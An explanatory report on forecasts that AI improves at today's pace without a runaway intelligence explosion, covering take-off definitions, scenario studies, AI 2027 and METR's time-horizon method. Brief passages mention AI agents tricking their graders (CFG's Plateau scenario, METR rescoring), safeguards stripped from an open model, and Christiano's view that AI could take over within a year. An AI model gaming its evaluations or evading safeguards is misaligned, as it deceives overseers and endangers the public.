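# AI progress at the current rate without a singularity: what the forecast assumes and what would follow from it

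## What does "current rate, no singularity" mean?

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly and fairly regularly for more than a decade. "Current rate, no singularity" describes a common family of forecasts that extend this trend, in which AI keeps improving at about today's pace without self-reinforcing, runaway acceleration. These forecasts have no single author or founding text. This report calls the future they describe the current-rate path. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time.

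The phrase assumes that AI capabilities will keep improving about as fast as they do now and that no self-sustaining acceleration will set in. Progress can change speed without such an acceleration, though people often treat the two assumptions as one. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives an example. On three of its four measures, progress has sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) roughly two to three times as steep as the line for other models. A slowdown, or a shift from one steady rate to a faster one, would violate the first assumption but not the second.

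A forecaster who expects AI to keep improving at today's pace has already ruled out a runaway for as long as that pace lasts, because in a runaway AI progress would accelerate under its own power. But a forecaster who rules out only a runaway has said very little about how fast AI will improve.

### Where the idea of a runaway comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

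Good's argument contains two ideas that now have separate names. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that this loop drives. Good inferred the explosion directly from the loop, and most of the later dispute is about that inference, because the loop can exist and still be weak. For example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), count AI systems producing or selecting training data for their successors as a form of recursive improvement, which they think is plausibly happening already.

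The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann said technological progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, but remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought the essential element was superhuman intelligence, which might come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He expected it to speed up progress so much that the singularity would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

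Vinge got that date range by extrapolating at the current rate. He assumed computer hardware would keep improving steadily and estimated roughly when machines would pass human intelligence. He expected the old rate to stop applying only after that point. If steady progress lasts long enough, it may well lead to superhuman AI without any explosion along the way, and Vinge would still call that a singularity. In the forecasts discussed here, "no singularity" means only that there is no self-sustaining acceleration.

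### Three shapes of growth

In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning, which explains why people use the word for runaway growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose three quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, the exponential one doubles every year, and the hyperbolic one doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on.

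| Months from the start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 120 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

The doubling times 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit in before month 24. The formula for this curve is x(t) = 24/(24 − t), with t in months, and it has a singularity in the strict sense at t = 24, where it divides by zero. Hyperbolic growth of this kind differs from exponential growth only in that the increase per month is proportional to the quantity squared (dx/dt = kx²) instead of the quantity itself (dx/dt = kx). The difference is hard to see early on, because all three curves reach 2 after a year and the hyperbolic one is the lowest at six months.

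No real quantity reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S long before then. They also note that people now use "singularity" for the result of any very rapid AI progress, even without a mathematical singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the cautionary example of a famous 1960 model that projected hyperbolic growth of the world's population, reaching an infinite number of people in 2026. Population did climb from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but United Nations projections from 2019 have it flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100. Denying a literal singularity therefore rules out almost nothing. The more important question is whether AI progress will follow the steep part of such a curve for long enough to matter. Thorstad cites a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom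 to show how steep advocates have thought the curve might be. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

Progress at the current rate usually means exponential growth, in which the percentage gain per year stays constant and the absolute gain gets bigger every year. The pace depends on the percentage. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty.

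AI's trends are much faster than either. One of them is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the horizon at a 50 per cent chance of success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon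 would grow in five years to about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. Neither projection requires a feedback loop or an increase in the percentage growth rate.

"Current rate" has a definite meaning only once the forecaster has named the measure, because the shape of the curve depends partly on which measure they choose. Epoch AI fits straight lines to its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and to the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line in the logarithm means the horizon itself grows exponentially, so the same models can show linear growth on the index and exponential growth in hours of work. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in abilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

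### A slow take-off is still explosive

Forecasters call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it a "take-off". They describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes, but their scales vary considerably. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005), Vinge contrasted a soft take-off that lasts years with a hard one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

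In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on the economy instead of the machines. In a slow take-off, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow take-off because he thought weaker AI would come first, speeding up AI research slightly and then modestly before any AI could speed it up dramatically, with visible effects at each stage.

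A "slow take-off" in Christiano's sense is much faster than the current-rate path. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. Christiano calls a take-off "slow" if the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so that people get some warning. By this standard almost all of economic history has been slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many, and found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC.

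Even a slow take-off may give little warning. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can do anything people can do and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output is about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years, total output is roughly 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The first one-year doubling is the last step, from 200 to 400. Output also doubles over the four years before that, given a little growth in human output, so the take-off counts as slow. Yet three years before the explosive year begins, the economy has grown by only 2 or 3 per cent over the previous year, an unremarkable rate.

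In the example, AI output grows at a constant rate, and the economy takes off because this steady exponential growth overtakes a nearly constant human contribution. An economic take-off therefore does not prove that an intelligence explosion has happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities could also advance sharply inside a laboratory before any economic effect appears. Still, someone who forecasts a slow take-off in Christiano's sense expects the one-year doubling to come, while most people who say "no singularity" mean that it won't, at least over the period they are discussing.

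### How the singularity could fail to come

Vinge returned to this possibility several times. The 1993 paper describes hardware performance levelling off because nobody manages to automate increasingly complex design work. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never work out how to write the software. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, demand for faster chips disappears, and Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) ends with no physical barrier in sight.

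In these futures AI never takes over AI research, but progress also stops, so they satisfy the "no singularity" assumption and break the "current rate" one. In a less gloomy version that fits both, models keep improving at today's pace and help with more and more of the work, but human researchers remain necessary for some of it, and their speed limits progress.

A second possibility is that AI does take over the research, but the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. Suppose AI that is twice as good gets research done twice as fast, but the next doubling needs three times as much research. That doubling then takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows. Thorstad expects something like this mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law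 going only by adding more people and money. Genewein and colleagues add that even fully automated researchers would have to wait for experiments to run and for someone to build chips and power supplies. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" camp, which holds that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and development from AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

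People could also hold development back. Vinge argued in 1993 that they could not, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only guarantees that somebody else gets there first. This is a strong argument that a ban would not last, but people inside the industry now propose restraint too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects a runaway to go very badly, and the ways he lists to avoid one include outsiders stopping the laboratories and the laboratories choosing to stop.

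These possibilities would leave the world in different positions. If AI cannot do the research, people still do something important better than AI, and a single technical advance might change that. If the feedback is weak, AI may match the best human researchers in every respect without causing an explosion, and this situation is more durable because it results from the nature of the problem. If people are holding AI back, the capacity for an explosion may exist all along, and progress stays steady only as long as the restraint lasts. Restraint would also probably slow progress below the current rate, unless it was designed to prevent only the acceleration. A forecast of "no singularity" is therefore hard to evaluate unless it gives the reason, since evidence against one reason may not count against the others.

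### Prediction, yardstick and planning assumption

People also put the current-rate path to different uses, and only one of them requires believing in it.

"Current rate, no singularity" can be read as a prediction. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that nothing serious will interrupt the recent pace before about 2030, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, though they allow that the present approach could equally hit its limits by then. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart has therefore assumed from the start that there will be no singularity, and finding none is not evidence against one.

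The current rate can serve as a yardstick for how much progress speeds up or slows down. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, uses it this way to describe economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress "at the current rate" into months. Anthropic's safety policy also includes a yardstick. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with automation a plausible cause of the difference. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, provides a similar measurement. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to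 October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

The current rate can serve as a baseline even if progress doesn't stay at that rate, but it has to be measured over fixed dates. If "current" means the most recent twelve months, a rate that doubles every year will always look normal a year later.

The path can be a useful planning assumption even for someone who thinks it is wrong. In a 2007 talk, Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but held that long-range planning is impractical in a world that has one, almost by definition. If it might not happen, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal, so the futures without it deserve planners' attention. Sarma and colleagues reach a compatible view from defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible, consequential contingencies without first agreeing on how likely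 they are. Their advice is awkward for anyone who plans on steady progress, though, because they warn against anchoring on futures that are comfortable and merely seem probable, and they want government agencies to prepare for AI scenarios with short timelines too.

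## How do forecasters describe steady progress, and how does it differ from a fast take-off?

Extending a trend line to 2030 gives a number, such as a time horizon in hours, but forecasters still have to work out what AI could do at that point. Two organisations have tried to do this by writing scenarios. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, wrote three and asked experts which would come closest to the truth.

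### The OECD's four scenarios

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped produce, includes the OECD's scenarios. Each scenario starts in 2025, assumes a different rate of progress and comes with a precedent from another technology.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and needs detailed prompting and checking | Passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots |
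| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can operate a computer, remember what matters and correct its own errors, but is poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s because the easy ones had gone |
| Progress continues | Works as an expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer, given high-level directions, and learns on the job to some extent | Moore's law |
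| Progress accelerates | Works as a human-level remote employee that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and pursues and revises broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD's "Progress continues" scenario describes the current-rate path. It requires larger training runs, stronger reasoning systems and new algorithms, with no serious shortage of computing power or data before 2030. The time horizon offers a rough check on this scenario. Bengio and colleagues put the horizon in 2025 at about 2.5 hours for a 50 per cent chance of success and 20 to 30 minutes for an 80 per cent chance. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 25 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon needs between eight and nine doublings to reach a month. At one doubling every seven months, that takes about five years, until 2030. The 50 per cent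 horizon would reach a month in early 2029. AI that does a month's work in 2030 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the old trend continued without speeding up, at least for the software and research tasks used to measure it.

In the first of the two slower scenarios, "Progress slows", developers only partly fix the weaknesses of current models, such as poor continual learning. Reasoning systems generalise to new problems less well than hoped, and investors fund less scaling because returns are lower. "Progress stalls" requires something more abrupt, such as a fundamental limit on existing methods or a sharp fall in investment. No stall began in 2025, though one could still come later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in May 2026 METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at a time horizon of 3 hours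 6 minutes for 80 per cent success. That is six to nine times the 2025 figure.

Even the OECD's fastest scenario, "Progress accelerates", falls short of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI coding assistants contribute more and more to AI development, but scaling and algorithmic breakthroughs drive much of the improvement. In 2030, AI can do a person's desk job, while robots still mostly lag behind people at physical work. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities for them.

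### Slow, moderate and rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly predictions from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability generally counts if AI is as reliable as professionals in that job were in 2025 and costs no more than they were paid for the same time.

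*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, reproduces the survey's slow scenario in full. In that scenario, AI can review the literature on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can resolve most customer complaints. On well-defined tasks of up to an hour, it matches a competent human assistant. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Some homes have a robot that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

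The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a moderate scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories, complete coding tasks that take a person five days, write high-quality novels and manage complex business roles. Robots can find their way around homes and do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. It runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

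The OECD named its scenarios after rates of progress, while the panel named its scenarios after end points, so the two sets don't match one to one. The panel's "slow" scenario could follow from a slowdown in 2026 or in 2029. Its moderate scenario is the closest to the current-rate path, although its five-day coding tasks are much shorter than the month-long tasks in the OECD's "Progress continues". Someone who expected the seven-month doubling to hold might reasonably be unsure whether to choose moderate or rapid.

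In the forum post, the critic objected that panellists had only these three options, with no way to choose "none", and that even the slowest was extremely fast. The critic called it nearly artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AGI outright, and thought the lowest option should have been stagnation or modest, incremental progress. The worry is that panellists who expect little change may anchor on the three descriptions, which all involve considerable change. The critic also pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site known for bullish AI forecasts, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

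One of the report's authors replied that the question asks which scenario matches reality best, so "slow" also covers everything slower and "rapid" everything faster. Extra scenarios would have lengthened the survey and made the answers worse. Other people had instead complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The author also said that LEAP should be judged as a portfolio of questions, some of which cover a wider range.

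This answers the complaint about missing options but not the one about anchoring, because a panellist can understand "best match" and still be influenced by the choices given. Measuring that influence would take at least two versions of the question. Wording can change forecasts a great deal. In an AI Impacts survey cited by the critic, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median date by 69 years.

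The objection that the "slow" scenario was nearly AGI now looks weaker. In Bengio and colleagues' figures for 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was at least five times the 80 per cent one. If that ratio still held for the Mythos preview, its 50 per cent horizon in May 2026 was more than 15 hours, well beyond the eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario. Real freelance jobs are messier than benchmark tasks, and this comparison doesn't cover the scenario's household robots, but the software part of the scenario looks closer to 2026 than to 2030.

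### Can there be business as usual?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *The future of AI* that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" because existing AI is capable enough to transform society. In its view, even the spread of today's models could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions.

In "Plateau", one of CFG's five scenarios, developers run short of good training data, their AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. Smaller, cheaper models then spread to phones and laptops. In one ending, people have time to adapt and doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches a freely downloadable model, a research collective removes its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms retailers and local governments.

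CFG's reason supports a weaker claim than the slogan. If today's AI *can* change work once it is widespread, society is unlikely to remain undisturbed in the long run, but it may do so for years where adoption is slow. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use after it matches human diagnosticians in research settings. CFG's main distinction is still right, because a forecaster can expect AI capabilities to keep advancing at the current rate without expecting daily life to stay the same.

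### AI 2027

The best-known contrasting case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with its model Agent-1 as it would in a week and a half without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

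By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain develop Agent-3, which codes better than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments take time to run and additional coding brings diminishing returns. Research is ten times faster in June and fifty times faster in September with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain then makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

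These figures apply only to algorithmic progress. In the story, algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the later part of the story. They divided the route to superintelligence into milestones and estimated how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then simulated how much sooner AI systems doing the research would reach each milestone, with the speed-up increasing along the way.

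| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: is vastly better at AI research than the best people | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
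| Artificial superintelligence: is much better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

The last column adds up to 118 years of human work, which fits into about a year only because the speed-up rises faster than the work gets harder. If the speed-up had stayed at five after the superhuman coder arrived, the three gaps would take about ten months, nearly four years and 19 years. The estimates leave out any increase in training computation, so more computing power would shorten these gaps, but the milestones would still come further and further apart. On these numbers, an AI that codes better than anyone could exist without leading to an intelligence explosion if later systems added little to the speed-up.

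Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their 80 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year gap, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year gap. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Their estimates therefore allow for something close to the current-rate path, although their median estimate is that superintelligence arrives about a year after the superhuman coder.

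A large speed-up in research can also be short-lived. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year. If research went 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but it would perhaps halve only five to ten times before the improvements ran out.

When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its forecasters' single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, so the story was never a median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the real acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the story.

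### The two paths compared

| | Steady progress | Fast take-off, as in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of growth | More computing power and data, and better algorithms, with people directing the research | AI systems that improve algorithms, while computing power grows at its usual rate |
| Change in the rate over time | Little: the percentage growth per year stays about the same | Large: the research speed-up goes from 1.5 times in early 2026 to 50 times in September 2027 |
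| Gap between milestones | About constant, with the time horizon doubling roughly every seven months | Shrinking: five months, then three, then one |
| Lead of the top developer | Stable if rivals keep pace: three months ahead means three months of ordinary progress | Growing: at a speed-up of 50, three months ahead means over 12 years of ordinary algorithmic research |
| Warning people get | Years, with each generation of models giving a fair idea of the next | Months, and less for people outside the company |

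Steady progress and a fast take-off differ most in how much the leading developer's lead matters. *AI 2027* begins with OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, a modest gap when everyone improves at the ordinary rate. By August 2027 the leading Chinese company is only two months behind, but its AI makes research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster. Two months at OpenBrain's pace equal about four years of algorithmic research without AI help. American rivals ask the government for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has too much support from the President. Diminishing returns would make the difference in capability smaller than the difference in research time, but the trailing companies would still be unlikely to catch up on their own.

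Secrecy also matters more as research speeds up. OpenBrain tells a few dozen officials about Agent-2 but does not tell Britain's AI Security Institute, because their agreement covers only models deployed externally. The public first gets something comparable in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Officials had found it easy to dismiss a twofold or threefold speed-up, and the White House understands what is happening only in August, four months before superintelligence. If AI keeps improving at its current rate, a company could still hide its best model, but a six-month delay would conceal only six months of ordinary progress.

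### How likely is each path?

When the Forecasting Research Institute first reported LEAP's view in 2025, it said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for the moderate one. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the figures were not quite probabilities. As the same forum critic pointed out, someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99 per cent sure would both answer 30. The institute reworded the result in December 2025 and now presents the 23 per cent as a predicted share of the panel.

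The institute later put the same kind of choice to a separate group in its study of AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The average economist gave 47 per cent to the moderate scenario and 14 per cent to the rapid one, leaving 39 per cent for the slow one. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61 per cent, AI experts 62 per cent and superforecasters 55 per cent. These are the most recent published weights for the three scenarios. LEAP still used the slow and rapid scenarios in June and July 2026, but as conditions for other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

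The panel looked more cautious when a question in April and May 2026 asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercial system that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. These answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's expectation that nearly a quarter of its members would choose "rapid" in 2030. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, and a system could resemble the rapid scenario without passing a test that covers every occupation. Still, the answers seem to depend a good deal on which question is asked.

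Sarma and colleagues list framing, anchoring and selection bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and note a long-standing tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The panel's forecast of 2050 was 24 years away, which is within that range. LEAP can at least track whether people change their minds, because it surveys the same panel more than once. Among panellists who answered both times, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average moved twice as far.

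Recent errors suggest that forecasters give too little weight to faster progress. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. In spring 2026 the median expert expected an 80 per cent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the Mythos preview nearly reached that before the survey had finished. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated progress. However,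 none of these results measures whether forecasters also underestimate the chance of a runaway.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration more directly in their pilot study of August 2025. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times faster, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two-year period. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent.

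The forecasters also said how particular findings would change their forecasts. If tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the experts' would stay almost unchanged at 20.5 per cent. They would learn little from better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks, since many already expected those by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

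Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world than about how likely it was. The study asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5 per cent, while the median expert gave each over 18 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The medians are not robust, because the study had only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The study is more useful for showing that people can agree on the odds of a sharp acceleration and still expect very different consequences.

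By November 2026 several prominent forecasters had moved towards expecting a fast take-off. Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow take-off allowed for years of visible warning. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to the same post. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

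A forecaster can also expect human-level AI to arrive much later than others do without expecting slower progress on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI attributes his disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, largely to their different views of how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

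## How fast is AI improving, and which rate counts as the current one?

Erdil and Lifland disagree about what benchmark scores show, but nearly every estimate of the "current rate" starts from them. Most forecasters use either METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before, so anyone who extends the current rate has to choose between the earlier rate and the faster recent one.

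### How METR builds a time horizon

A benchmark score of 70 per cent is a poor guide to what useful work a model can do. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed instead measuring ability by how long humans take to do the tasks a model can complete, and METR has used the same basic procedure since.

METR starts with tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours.

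METR then times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

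Next, the AI model attempts every task six times, with tools that let it run code and read the results. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program and rescore those runs.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

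where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. The curve gives it a 94 per cent chance of completing a 12-minute task, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. So a model can have a long horizon and still be far from reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

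A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's contractors don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is what a freelancer or new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less. The even odds of success at that length are an average, and a model's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

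### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

A single benchmark can measure progress for only a short time. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a new, harder benchmark is useless for comparing them with old models that score zero. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses a method from educational testing, in which examiners compare students who sat different papers by using the students and questions that the papers have in common.

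The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI estimates all of them together so that they fit this equation as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

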